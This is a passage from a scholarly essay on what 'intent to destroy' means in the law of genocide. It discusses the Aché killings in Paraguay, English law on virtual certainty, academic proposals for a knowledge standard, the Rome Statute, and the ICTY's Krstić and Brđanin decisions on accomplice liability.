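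Foot thought the claim ridiculous, because the death is too close to what the cavers aim at. But it is hard to say what "close" means. The counterfactual test gives the cavers some support, since they would be glad if the man somehow survived in pieces. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument about the terror bomber, who strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. The militia leader could say that he only needed the villages to be empty. If courts accepted such arguments, hardly anyone who killed for a further end would count as intending to kill.

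One answer is that a result is close if it is certain to follow. This counts the cavers as intending to kill, but it also counts the mine director, so it erases the distinction between means and side effects. Another answer is that a result is close if it is the same event as the one the agent aims at. Blowing a man to pieces is the same event as killing him. But this test may not count the militia leader as intending to kill, because emptying a village is not the same event as killing the people in it.

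The American philosopher Warren Quinn suggested in 1989 asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that furthers his plan, and harms them by doing so. The militia leader does, since his plan is to do something to the villagers, while the director does not, since the villagers have no part in his plan. This test sorts the examples correctly, but it leaves open whether the agent intended the deaths themselves, a question that a court applying the words "intent to destroy" cannot easily avoid.

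### Replacing a people

The same difficulty arises when someone aims to replace one group with another. If a government wants its own settlers to replace the people of a valley, does it thereby aim at those people's absence?

There is a good argument that it does. Replacing a thing means having something else instead of it. A glazier who replaces a window can't say he meant to put in the new pane and merely foresaw that the old one would go. If the valley's people stayed, the government would have added settlers without replacing anyone. Officials would have to find a way around the obstacle of their presence, and on Bratman's account, people look for ways around obstacles to what they intend.

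The opposing argument is that "replace" often describes a result rather than an aim. A supermarket may replace a village shop even though the supermarket's owners wanted only customers and might not have minded if the shop had survived. Similarly, a government might want land for its settlers and be content for the existing people to stay if there were room. Their disappearance would then be a side effect, even if every official expected it and called the policy "replacement".

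The better test is what the planners would count as success. They are aiming at the old group's absence if they would consider the project failed or unfinished while that group remained, but not if the newcomers' arrival alone would satisfy them. The word used in the policy document is only evidence of their aim.

Even then, a government that wants a valley without its people can try to drive them out rather than destroy them, and courts have distinguished expulsion from genocide for that reason. The distinction disappears if the group has nowhere else to live and the planners know it. Someone who aims to remove a people from everywhere they could survive aims at something very close to their destruction, and the cavers' excuse would work no better for him.

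### The Aché

The killing of the Aché, hunter-gatherers in the forests of eastern Paraguay, raised these questions in practice. Valiente (2020), in *El genocidio aché*, recounts how Alfredo Stroessner's dictatorship opened a road through the northern Aché's territory from the late 1960s. Ranchers, timber traffickers and farm workers followed. Paraguayans, regularly joined by soldiers, hunted the Aché, killed adults, and captured children, whom they sold or kept as servants. The authorities moved survivors to a reservation run by an army sergeant, where many died of disease, hunger and lack of medical care.

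Nobody knows how many died. Greenawalt cites an estimate that the killers destroyed as many as half of the northern Aché between 1962 and 1972. A Paraguayan truth commission later identified 179 dead and suggested that 60 to 70% of all Aché had died between 1960 and 1978.

The defence minister, General Marcial Samaniego, admitted there were "victims and victimizers" but said the third element of genocide, intent, was missing. As Greenawalt summarises the defence, the purpose was to further economic development, not to destroy the Aché as a group.

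That answer is incomplete, because development may have been the end and the destruction of the Aché could still have been the means. If officials wanted the Aché dead so that ranchers could use the forest, they were in the same position as the militia leader. They were closer to the mine director if they wanted the road and the ranches and did not care what happened to anyone in the way. Greenawalt thinks these cases can be hard to tell apart. He contrasts targeting a people as an obstacle to development with clearing land in "discriminatory indifference" to their lives.

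The hunts themselves are easier to classify, because men who track families through a forest and shoot them intend to kill them. But this does not establish what the ministry intended, or whether the hunters wanted to destroy the Aché as a people or only to get land and servants. It would help to know whether the killing would have continued if the Aché had moved peacefully to another forest, but the minister's answer does not address this.

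International bodies did little to find out. In 1975 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights provisionally concluded that Paraguay's policy was to assimilate and protect the Aché, not to commit genocide, although the government had not replied to the complaint. Two years later the commission found "very serious violations" of rights including life and liberty, and asked Paraguay to punish those responsible. The UN Commission on Human Rights examined the case in closed sessions from 1978 and dropped it in 1981. In one session Brazil's delegate defended Paraguay by citing the difficulty of balancing development against the needs of indigenous people.

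Anthropologists David Maybury-Lewis and James Howe investigated for the US government's aid agency in 1978. *The Aché and Guaraní* (Reed and Renshaw, 2012) calls their report perhaps the most objective account of the period. Maybury-Lewis and Howe found no evidence of an explicit policy of extermination and blamed settlers, extractive industry and the expansion of national society. But they also argued that the government's failure to protect indigenous groups amounted to a de facto policy of destroying them. They were describing destruction that the state allowed, which is not enough for genocidal intent on the purpose reading.

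In 2008, the truth commission similarly found that the facts might match some of the objective elements of genocide, but that it had too little evidence of an intention to destroy the Aché. It added that this finding did not rule out the crime. An Aché federation joined a criminal complaint in Argentina in 2014, but TRIAL International's *Former Paraguayan officials* records that the proceedings closed in 2017. The Aché survive and are still fighting for land.

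Valiente blames the outcome partly on a restrictive reading of intent. That seems fair, though the weak investigations mattered too. A knowledge standard would have shifted the focus to what officials knew about the hunts, which is easier to establish than what they hoped the hunts would achieve, but it would still have required an investigation.

### Virtual certainty

Courts can avoid some of these puzzles by treating a result as intended if the defendant was sure enough of it. English law has long done this. Greenawalt cites an 1868 case in which Barrett tried to free two prisoners by blowing up a wall, knowing that people lived nearby. The residents' deaths did nothing to help him, but the court convicted him because he had foreseen death or serious injury.

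The modern English rule comes from *R v Woollin* (1998). If a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, a jury may find that he intended it only if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew this. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son across a room, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that Woollin wanted to kill him, but in England an intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder. The trial judge told the jurors they could find that intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords decided that this was too broad and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

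Under this rule, the cavers can't avoid blame by describing their aim narrowly. They know the man's death will follow from blowing him up, so nobody needs to decide whether the two are "close". But the mine director is also to blame, and so is the strategic bomber who is sure that the factory's neighbours will die, unless he has some separate justification.

*Woollin* does not settle what intent means in the Genocide Convention. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, said that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law. Off reports that the Law Commission of England would use the expanded meaning of intent when a judge believes justice may not be done without it. The expanded meaning therefore looks like a remedy for hard cases rather than a full account of intent.

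### What people call intentional

Ordinary speakers do not apply the distinction consistently either. In a study published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme, which causes the harm. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

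The chairman's aim, foresight and indifference were the same in both stories. Yet 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other readers said he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe then gave 42 people a military version. A lieutenant sends a squad to take a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. In one story the order moves them into the line of fire, and some of them die. In the other it moves them out of danger. 77% said that the lieutenant intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, but only 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it.

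Knobe concluded that people's moral view of a side effect influences whether they call it intentional. Some critics think this is a mistake people make when they want to blame someone. If they are right, courts risk making the same mistake, because few results provoke more blame than the destruction of a people. If Knobe is right that the moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, his finding gives some support to the view that a person can intentionally destroy a group without seeking to. It may support that view less in the case of the mine director, who regrets the deaths, than in the case of someone as indifferent as the chairman.

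People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a follow-up published in 2004, Knobe asked whether it had been the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, and most people said no. The Convention's phrase, "with intent to destroy", is closer to that wording than to asking whether someone acted "intentionally".

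## The case for treating knowledge as enough

Most scholars who think knowledge should be enough for genocide have been thinking of people such as the commander of a death camp, who follows orders, knows exactly what the killing will achieve, and may not care whether his victims' people survive. They have not been concerned with side effects, so it is a separate question whether their theories also cover the mine director, who destroys a people that nobody wants destroyed.

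### Greenawalt's standard

Under the standard that Greenawalt proposed, a person has genocidal intent if all of these are true:

- he is "otherwise liable" for one of the five acts, such as killing members of the group;
- he acted in furtherance of a campaign;
- the campaign targeted members of a protected group;
- he knew that its "goal or manifest effect" was the destruction of the group, in whole or in part.

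The word "liable" means that the act must already be a crime, such as murder. Knowing that the group will be destroyed then makes that crime a graver one. The standard adds knowledge as a ground for guilt and keeps purpose as another. The white racist in Ambos's example acts alone, outside any campaign, but he would still be guilty because of his purpose.

Somebody must have chosen the victims because they belonged to the group, but it need not have been the defendant. A guard who kills whichever prisoners arrive only has to know how other people chose them, and he doesn't have to hate them. There is some evidence that the killers at Srebrenica were after men of fighting age, and Greenawalt thinks it would make no difference if they used Muslim identity only to pick out possible enemy soldiers. He admits that the word "intent" does not imply that victims must be chosen for their group membership.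 He bases that condition on the Convention's references to "members of the group" and on the drafters' concern with persecution.

The phrase "goal or manifest effect" covers two situations. Either someone is trying to destroy the group and the defendant knows it, or the campaign is plainly destroying the group, whether or not anyone wants it to.

The words "in part" create a difficulty, because a man who murders two people for their religion knows that he is destroying two members of a group. To avoid convicting him of genocide, Greenawalt requires awareness of "a very serious threat" to the survival of the whole group or of a clearly defined segment, such as the Kosovo Albanians. The threatened harm must be large, but the defendant need not be certain that it will happen. He can know that a campaign seriously threatens a people without knowing that it will destroy them, which is closer to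 recklessness.

The mine director is not guilty under this standard. He knows that the people on the river will die, but neither he nor anyone else picked them out. He would be guilty only if knowledge alone were enough, as the prosecutors in the Jelisić appeal proposed.

Suppose the owner of another mine uses forced labourers, all taken from one small people because nobody will defend them. He knows that the dust will kill nearly all of them, but he needs their work and would be glad if they survived longer. He is innocent of genocide on the purpose reading, because he does not seek the people's destruction. Under Greenawalt's standard he is guilty, because he targeted them and their destruction is the manifest effect.

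### People who carry out other people's plans

One of Greenawalt's two reasons for his standard is that the purpose reading works badly for subordinates. International criminal law does not generally accept superior orders as a defence. But a killer who says the destruction was his superiors' aim, not his, is denying that he had the intent that makes the killing genocide, rather than offering a defence. Lebanon's delegate noticed this problem in 1948 and persuaded the drafting committee to leave superior orders out of the text.

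Greenawalt's example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. An Israeli court tried him in 1961 under a law that closely followed the definition of genocide. The judges inferred his intent from the "very wide compass" of his activities, which is reasonable because his job amounted to organising the destruction of a people. Greenawalt then imagines that Eichmann had run only one camp, where he oversaw the killing of whoever arrived. He would have known that he was destroying a people, but he could have done the job without any attitude towards them. On the purpose reading, a prosecutor would have to show that he personally wanted them destroyed. Greenawalt doubts that this desire should matter, even where a prosecutor can prove it.

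He also worries that courts applying a strict rule will be tempted to find a purpose that was not there. The judges who heard Eichmann's appeal wrote of his "fanatical enthusiasm". The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, thought he had nothing personal against Jews. Later historians have argued that she was wrong about him, but there must have been other officials who fitted her description.

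Mohan (2025), in *Reframing Genocide*, adds that judges can draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Jelisić's trial judges found that he lacked genocidal intent partly because he took pleasure in killing, while the Israeli judges counted Eichmann's supposed bloodthirstiness against him.

Criminologists have found that people join in mass killing for many reasons. Ambos's chapter in Smeulers (2010), *Collective Violence and International Criminal Justice*, lists nine types of killer identified by the sociologist Michael Mann. Some believe in the cause or share a common prejudice. Others enjoy violence, fear for their own lives, want a promotion or the victim's property, or don't want to let down their comrades. Mann thinks almost all real perpetrators had mixed motives. It is hard to believe that all of these killers wanted to destroy a people, although a motive is not an intent,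 and a careerist may adopt his employer's aim to get ahead.

When people knowingly help destroy a group without wanting its destruction, courts can often convict them as accomplices of the leaders who did want it. Greenawalt finds this awkward because it treats the person who does the killing as a helper in somebody else's crime.

### Cambodia

Greenawalt's other reason is that in some campaigns even the leaders' aims are unclear. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed an estimated 1.5 million people, about a fifth of the population. It treated the Chams, a Muslim ethnic minority, especially harshly, but in the name of communism. Its leaders may have wanted to destroy the Chams, or they may have wanted everyone in Cambodia to live the same way and not cared whether the Chams assimilated or died.

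Greenawalt uses the term "negative persecutions" for campaigns whose perpetrators see a group's language or customs as a threat but are indifferent to whether the group survives. Under the purpose reading, they would not be guilty of genocide, even if they singled out the group and killed much of it. Officials who wanted the Aché's forest might not be guilty either, for a similar reason.

The historian Ben Kiernan argued that the Khmer Rouge did have the required purpose, citing among other evidence that they often forced Chams to eat pork. That shows discrimination, but it fits forced assimilation at least as well as destruction. A knowledge standard would avoid this problem, because a court would only have to ask whether the people responsible knew what the campaign was doing to the Chams as a group.

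The example is weaker now than it was in 1999. In 2018 the Cambodian war crimes court convicted Nuon Chea, the Khmer Rouge's deputy leader, of genocide against the Chams, although he died before the court could decide his appeal. So judges can sometimes find a purpose behind an ambiguous ideology, though Greenawalt might reply that these judges felt pressure to find one.

### How far the standard could fall

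Among the scholars who depart from the purpose reading, Ambos changes the least. He still requires purpose from leaders and mid-level organisers, and accepts knowledge only for the "foot soldiers" who do the killing. To be guilty of genocide, a foot soldier must know that the masterminds seek the group's destruction.

Ambos gives four reasons for treating foot soldiers differently:

- genocide normally needs an organisation, and the people who run it set its aim;
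- foot soldiers contribute so little to the overall result that they resemble assistants, who do not need to share the aim;
- genocide grew out of crimes against humanity, for which it is enough to know of the wider attack;
- a soldier who knowingly takes part shows contempt for the group whether or not he wants it destroyed.

These are good reasons for convicting the guard, but they make it hard to explain why Ambos doesn't extend them to organisers like Eichmann, who he says must share the leaders' purpose. An official who plans the deportation trains, knows where they go and thinks only of his career would be harder to convict as a principal than the guard who meets them, although the official has more power and probably knows more. In his chapter on criminology, Ambos also cites the finding that Nazi leaders explained themselves by obedience, ambition and fear, much as their subordinates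 did. He concludes that motivation seems to depend more on a person's character than on rank. He can answer that motives are not intentions, but the finding still suggests that rank is a poor guide to what people intend.

Hans Vest and Claus Kress, as Ambos summarises them, separate the individual's act from the collective action it is part of. For Vest, a person has genocidal intent if he is practically certain of the consequences of the whole campaign. Kress says that a typical low-level perpetrator must know of the collective genocidal attack and accept that the group may be at least partly destroyed (*dolus eventualis*).

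Kress's combination responds to a real problem. A recruit can know that his army is trying to destroy a people without knowing whether it will succeed. Ambos goes further and argues that nobody can know of a group's ultimate destruction in advance, since it lies in the future and people can only hope for it. That can't be right in general, because the mine director knows what his poison will do, just as anyone knows what will happen to a man who falls off a tower.

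Other writers have also moved towards a knowledge standard. Katherine Goldsmith argued for a knowledge-based approach in 2010, and Mohan groups her with Greenawalt and Vest. William Schabas defended the purpose reading in the first edition of his genocide textbook (2000), but by the second (2009) he preferred to ask what perpetrators knew about the plan or policy.

Otto Triffterer would accept a lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, even without knowledge of anyone else's plan. He thinks the text and drafting history are inconclusive. Given what the crime is meant to protect, he sees no difference between a killer who wants the group destroyed and one who accepts that it may be. Ambos suspects that Triffterer's main concern is how hard it is to prove special intent.

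Alicia Gil Gil reaches a similar result by comparing genocide with attempted crimes. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a warehouse and accepts that the night guard may die. In some legal systems he can be guilty of attempted murder if the guard escapes, because he was fully resolved to start the fire and accepted the death. Gil Gil thinks a person can likewise be fully resolved to carry out a series of killings while only accepting that they may destroy a group. Ambos replies that the definition of an attempt does not usually include anything like an "intent to destroy". This seems fair, since the comparison explains why the group need not perish but not why accepting its possible destruction is enough.

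The sociologist Leo Kuper proposed the lowest standard in 1985, writing that intent is established if an act's "foreseeable consequences" are, or seem likely to be, the destruction of a group. Taken literally, this would allow the conviction of someone who never thought about the group. Greenawalt rejects it as too open-ended and insists that the defendant must actually have known.

### Mohan's structures

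Mohan thinks all these scholars are wrong to look for the intent to destroy inside individual minds. She would treat it as a feature of the "structural context", meaning the laws, institutions, norms and practices within which people act. Structures have no minds, but she argues that they can steer people's behaviour towards a particular end, sometimes without anybody directing them.

Mohan suggests that a genocidal context should include both ideological and repressive structures aimed at destroying a protected group. Ideological structures, such as propaganda and discriminatory laws, may not threaten the group's existence without violence or coercion. Repressive structures, such as an army that attacks villages, may not be directed at a particular group if no ideology singles it out.

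Mohan's main example is Myanmar. A 1982 citizenship law gave priority to "national races", and the government left the Rohingya off the list. Officials later took away their identity cards, required them to get permission to marry, and limited them to two children per family. After mass violence in 2012, more than 100,000 Rohingya were confined to camps. By the time of the army's operations in 2016 and 2017, an observer could have foreseen the outcome without knowing what any general privately wanted. She hopes that if knowledge were enough, states would find it harder to excuse inaction by saying that intent is uncertain.

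A prosecutor would still have to prove that an individual defendant committed one of the five acts with intent and knowledge, including awareness of the genocidal context. Mohan distinguishes this from Greenawalt's test, which is whether the defendant knew that the group would be destroyed. That is knowledge of a consequence, whereas her test is whether he knew a circumstance, namely what kind of system he was working in. She expects the two tests to have similar results in most trials.

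Mohan's reading of the treaty is the weakest part of the argument. Article II covers "acts committed with intent to destroy" and, as she says, does not specify whose intent. But readers normally take a law about acts committed with intent to mean the intent of the person who commits them. Mohan objects that this would make every killing a separate genocide, so there would have been thousands of genocides in Rwanda. That is an odd way to describe what happened, but courts can accept it.

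### When nobody seeks the destruction

The camp commander and the slaver both know that they are destroying a people. The commander's superiors want that people destroyed, so the killings are already genocide and the court must decide who shares the guilt. Nobody in the slaver's case wants the people destroyed, so the killings are genocide only if his knowledge is enough to make them so.

Many arguments for a knowledge standard therefore don't support convicting the slaver. Foot soldiers can resemble assistants only if a leader has a purpose for them to assist. The difficulty of proving what subordinates wanted is a reason to stop asking about it, but not a reason to convict someone when everyone agrees that neither he nor anyone else wanted the destruction.

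The argument that does apply here is that the Convention exists to protect groups. Adrián Agenjo develops it in *Expanding the Limits of Genocidal Intent* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024). He would find genocidal intent whenever a person takes part in a campaign or attack knowing that it has "the goal or effect of annihilating the group". He relies on the ICJ's statement that the Convention's object is to safeguard the very existence of certain groups, and on the harm principle, the idea that the state may punish people to prevent harm to others. A group suffers the same harm whether its destroyers wanted its destruction or merely knew of it.

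On his account, the definition mentions intent so that courts can convict people before the harm is complete, as the law of attempts allows. If that is the purpose, it would be perverse to use the same words to acquit people who do destroy a group while wanting something else.

This is the best argument for convicting the slaver, but it is incomplete. The harm principle helps to decide what the state may punish, and the slaver's conduct is already criminal as enslavement and extermination. The principle does not settle whether his crime should also be called genocide. Agenjo answers that other crimes fail to capture why certain groups are "collectively attacked". That reply works well for the slaver, who chose one people to work to death, but less well for the mine director, who attacked nobody in particular.

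The theories differ as follows:

| Theory | What the defendant must have in mind | Does it reach a destruction that nobody seeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambos | Leaders and organisers must seek the destruction; foot soldiers must know that the leaders seek it | No |
| Kress | Knowledge of a collective genocidal attack, and acceptance that the group may be destroyed | Probably not, since an attack nobody aims at a group's destruction is hard to call genocidal |
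| Vest | Practical certainty about the consequences of the whole campaign | Probably |
| Greenawalt | Knowledge that destruction is the campaign's goal or manifest effect | Yes, if the campaign targets members of the group |
| Agenjo, in Völkerrechtsblog | Knowledge that destruction is the goal or effect of the campaign or attack | Yes, if there is a campaign or attack |
| Triffterer | Acceptance that the group may be destroyed | Yes |
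| Kuper | Nothing, if the destruction was foreseeable | Yes |
| Mohan | Awareness of a structural context directed at destruction | Only if the structures are directed at it |

Ambos says explicitly that an army that wants to control a region does not intend to destroy the group living there if the destruction is only "an unwelcome side-effect". Vest's position is less clear, because he refers to a "genocidal campaign", which may imply that someone has a genocidal aim. But in another work, he and Günter Heine argued that the collective nature of genocide makes it impossible to separate results from side effects, which suggests that he would include both.

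Mohan's theory could cover a destruction that no individual wants, for example if hostile laws and propaganda kept sending labourers from a despised minority to deadly mines while each official thought only of his quota. It would not cover the mine director, or a lone slaver whose society had nothing against his victims.

### Does Article 30 settle the matter?

Greenawalt notes that his standard matches the broad definition of intent in Article 30 of the Rome Statute. If that definition applies to "intent to destroy", then knowledge is already enough at the ICC. The case law of the ICTY and ICTR would then be a poor guide to how the ICC should read the phrase, because their statutes contained no such general definition.

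Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided". Supporters of the knowledge reading can argue that nothing in the Statute sets a different standard for genocide. Opponents can reply that the definition of genocide sets one, by requiring a further intent beyond the ordinary one, or that the history of the crime does. Greenawalt concedes that this leads back to the original question of whether "intent" has a special meaning in genocide.

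The article's wording is a more basic obstacle. It requires intent and knowledge for a crime's "material elements", the facts that must exist or come about, such as a death and the victim's membership of the group. The group's destruction is not one of them, since genocide can be complete while the group survives. Ambos accordingly treats Article 30 as the rule for general intent, and the intent to destroy as additional. The article's definition of intent is also expressly "for the purposes of this article". Judges might still apply that definition to the intent to destroy, because it would be strange for "intent" to change meaning within one statute, but the article does not oblige them to.

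The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which helps its judges interpret the offences, gives the purpose reading slight support. A draft from December 1999 referred to whether the accused "knew" that the conduct would destroy the group. The final version left this out and kept only the requirement of intent. The negotiating states had evidently considered an explicit knowledge test and decided not to include it, though the word "intent", which they kept, is ambiguous.

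Even if Article 30 did apply, it would support only some of the arguments for a lower standard. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, decided that the article does not cover *dolus eventualis*. It would therefore support Greenawalt's and Vest's positions but not Triffterer's, and certainly not Kuper's.

### Legality, dilution and war

Lowering the standard might mean convicting people of a crime that the law had not clearly defined when they acted. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires the ICC to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy. Ambos thinks that a knowledge standard for foot soldiers is compatible with this rule, because lawyers in many countries use "intent" to include knowledge, but that *dolus eventualis* is not. This seems about right, although strict construction still counts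 against a knowledge standard if "intent" is ambiguous. Mohan answers the related objection that the law is already settled by pointing out that the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia dealt with only two situations, and that the ICJ had decided only two genocide cases when she wrote. But a defendant could still reasonably have relied on those few decisions.

Another objection is that a lower standard would dilute the crime. Ambos calls the purpose requirement for leaders a "preventative bulwark" against relabelling ordinary crimes against humanity as genocide for political reasons. Greenawalt argues that a knowledge standard would still separate genocide from crimes against humanity, because someone can commit a crime against humanity without knowing whether any particular group will survive.

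His reply works well if the defendant must actually know that the group will be destroyed, but less well if the standard is based on risk. Almost any large massacre of a small minority puts the minority's future in some danger, and many killers must realise this. Many massacres could therefore count as genocide under Triffterer's standard, and also under Greenawalt's own if judges relied on his phrase "a very serious threat". Greenawalt accepts that the fear of dilution is most persuasive when nobody selected the victims for their group membership, as in the mine director's case.

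War raises the hardest cases, because commanders often know that their attacks will kill huge numbers of people from one nation. In the late 1960s the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial body that the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up, accused the United States of genocide in Vietnam. Jean-Paul Sartre, who took part, conceded that the Americans responsible might not have been fully conscious of their intentions, but thought that the logic of their policy presupposed genocide. The philosopher Hugo Bedau found the accusation weak under any theory of criminal intent.

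Agenjo wrote about a more recent dispute, South Africa's case against Israel at the ICJ over the war in Gaza. Israel told the court that it was acting in self-defence, trying to rescue hostages and working to limit harm to civilians. Agenjo thinks such strategic aims should not defeat an accusation of genocide if the state knows that its actions are destroying a group. These aims may be a complete answer on the purpose reading, but on his reading the case would depend on what the campaign was doing to the group and what the state's leaders knew about it, both of which could still be disputed.

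Greenawalt argues that a knowledge standard would not turn war into genocide, because the underlying act must itself be a crime. He imagines a long war of attrition that decimates a country's population but is fought within the laws of war. The commanders might know what they were doing to the enemy nation, but they would not be guilty of genocide because their killings would not be murder. This fitted the case law when he wrote, since the judges in *Akayesu* had interpreted "killing" as murder. The ICJ has since affirmed, in its Myanmar judgment, that a killing can be an underlying act of genocide even if the laws of war allow it. That does little harm while courts also require a purpose to destroy the group. Under a knowledge standard, it could make a commander guilty of genocide for a campaign in which every attack was lawful.

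## When someone else's purpose is enough

People who do not seek a group's destruction can be convicted in connection with genocide, even on the purpose reading. Suppose the chairman of another mining company wants a small people dead because they keep winning land claims against him. He tells his chief engineer to run the waste pipe into their river. The engineer knows why, has nothing against the people, and builds the pipe because it is his job. The engineer does not commit genocide himself, but a court can hold him responsible for helping the chairman commit it.

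Lawyers call the rules that allow this "modes of liability". They concern how a person is connected to a crime and are separate from the definition of the crime.

### A general who knew

Radislav Krstić took command of the Drina Corps of the Bosnian Serb army on 13 July 1995, as the mass executions of Srebrenica's men were beginning. Officers of the army's Main Staff, under General Ratko Mladić, directed the killings but did not have enough men and equipment, so they used those of the Drina Corps. Its military police escorted prisoners to an execution site, and its excavators and bulldozers helped bury the dead.

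The trial judges inferred genocidal intent from what Krstić knew, but on appeal the ICTY (2004) held that his knowledge was not enough to prove that intent. His contacts with the officers involved showed at most that he knew what they were doing. The appeal judges gave no weight to his insults about Muslims because such language is common among soldiers in wartime.

Other evidence suggested that Krstić did not share the genocidal intent. He had ordered that no harm come to the civilians the army was bussing out of the area, and a witness said he had wanted to let a column of Muslim men pass. The judges concluded that he intended to drive the population out. Some Main Staff officers intended that too, but as a step towards destroying the group. The judges refused to attribute that aim to Krstić just because he had worked on the same operation.

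The Appeals Chamber convicted Krstić of aiding and abetting genocide rather than committing it. Aiding and abetting requires a substantial contribution to the crime and knowledge of the principal's specific intent, but the helper need not share that intent. Krstić knew of the intent from 15 July 1995 at the latest. He also knew that the Main Staff could not carry out its plan without his corps, and he let the Main Staff use the corps.

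The judges found the same rule for helpers in French, German, Swiss and English law, but noted that most American jurisdictions require the helper to share the principal's intent. They also accepted, without deciding, that "complicity in genocide", which Article III of the Genocide Convention punishes separately, might require specific intent where it covers more than aiding and abetting. In 1948 the British delegate proposed adding the word "deliberate" to that phrase, and several other delegates replied that complicity obviously had to be intentional. This exchange is weak evidence that complicity requires specific intent, since the delegates may have meant only that the help must be deliberate.

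The judges cut Krstić's sentence from 46 years to 35. They said that his lack of genocidal intent significantly reduced his responsibility, and they also took account of his limited role and his order to treat Muslims humanely. Judge Shahabuddeen would have kept the conviction as a principal but agreed with the sentence.

The trial judges had not identified which members of the Main Staff were the principals. The appeal judges said this did not matter, because a court can convict a helper even if nobody has tried or identified the principals. But prosecutors still have to prove that somebody had genocidal intent and that the helper knew it.

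### Helping under the Rome Statute

The ICC's rule on assistance is stricter. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. The helper apparently has to want his help to make the crime easier, not just know that it will. Krstić might not have met this test, since the evidence suggested that he did not support the plan.

Article 25(3)(d) would probably have covered him. It applies to people who contribute "in any other way" to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Someone who lends bulldozers to a group that he knows is committing genocide can therefore be guilty without wanting the genocide to succeed.

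The statute of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, set up to try those behind the 2005 assassination of former prime minister Rafiq Hariri, contains almost the same rule. In a ruling on the law it would apply, the tribunal suggested that "knowledge" of the group's intention could include foreseeing a crime and willingly taking the risk (Special Tribunal for Lebanon, 2011). This seems to stretch the word too far, because a person who thinks his associates might commit genocide does not know that they intend to.

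### Crimes that grow out of another plan

Krstić was also convicted of crimes he had not planned and might not have known about. Tens of thousands of Muslim civilians had fled to Potočari, near Srebrenica, where other Serb forces murdered, beat and abused some of them. Krstić had given orders not to harm the civilians, but the ICTY's appeal judges still held him responsible because he had joined a plan to force them out, and such violence was a natural and foreseeable consequence of that plan.

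Under extended joint criminal enterprise, often called JCE III, a person who joins one criminal plan can be responsible for a different crime that another participant commits. He must have been aware that the crime was a foreseeable consequence and gone ahead anyway.

A month before the Krstić appeal, the same tribunal had allowed prosecutors to use this doctrine for genocide. Radoslav Brđanin was a Bosnian Serb politician accused of taking part in a campaign to drive out non-Serbs. The trial judges dismissed the genocide charge to the extent that it relied on extended joint criminal enterprise, because being aware of a risk of genocide falls short of specific intent. The appeal judges reinstated it in the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal* (2004). They said the trial judges had confused the requirements for committing genocide with the requirements for holding someone else responsible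 for it.

For example, a man who agrees with others to expel a population can be guilty of genocide if one of them goes further and commits it. Prosecutors must show he could reasonably foresee that someone would commit one of the listed acts, such as killing, with genocidal intent.

The judges compared extended joint criminal enterprise with aiding and abetting, which does not require the helper to share the intent either. But an aider must know of the principal's intent, while a participant in an extended enterprise only has to foresee that somebody may form it. The tribunal also treated such participants as having committed the crime, not as having helped. It is hard to see why someone who only foresaw the risk of genocide could be convicted as a perpetrator when Krstić, who knew about the genocide, was convicted only as a helper.

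Judge Shahabuddeen agreed with the result in Brđanin's case but was uneasy about convicting anyone without intent. He argued that foresight could prove intent in these circumstances. He wrote that a person who willingly takes the risk that his associates will commit genocide has a specific intent that applies if they do. This reasoning makes the doctrine more consistent, but it comes close to accepting *dolus eventualis* for genocide, less than three years after the same tribunal had required that a perpetrator seek the group's destruction.

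IWPR's *Genocide Without Intent* reports that the judges trying Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president, soon followed the Brđanin decision when they refused to drop genocide charges. Milošević died before they reached a verdict. Brđanin was acquitted of genocide in September 2004 because the prosecution had not proved that anyone had committed it in his region.

### The courts that refused to follow

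Opinio Juris' *The ECCC Issues a Landmark Decision on JCE III* (2010) sets out two common objections to the doctrine. The first is that it punishes people for crimes they neither carried out nor intended. If soldiers agree to pillage a village and one of them commits rape, any comrade who foresaw that possibility is also guilty of rape. The second is that the ICTY invented the doctrine, since none of the cases from the Second World War applied it and few countries have an equivalent.

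The Cambodian war crimes court (ECCC) accepted the objection about custom. Its pre-trial judges decided in 2010 that the doctrine had not been part of customary international law when the Khmer Rouge were in power. The trial judges agreed, and the ECCC Co-Prosecutors (2014) appealed, arguing that senior leaders could be liable for crimes outside the common plan that they had reasonably foreseen. The court's highest chamber ruled the appeal inadmissible because its outcome could not change the verdict, but addressed the question when it decided the defendants' own appeals. According to the ECCC's *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement* (2016), the chamber found no legal basis in 1975 for holding people liable for crimes outside the common purpose.

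This ruling applies to every crime, not just genocide, and concerns the law of the 1970s. Foresight remains important under it. The judges held that a common purpose includes crimes that serve as a means to a further goal, and that the mental element required depends on the crime. When the Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh in 1975, they forced at least two million people out during the hottest part of the year. The leaders knew that the most vulnerable were likely to die and went ahead. That was enough for murder, for which the court accepted *dolus eventualis*, but it would not be enough for genocide if genocide requires purpose.

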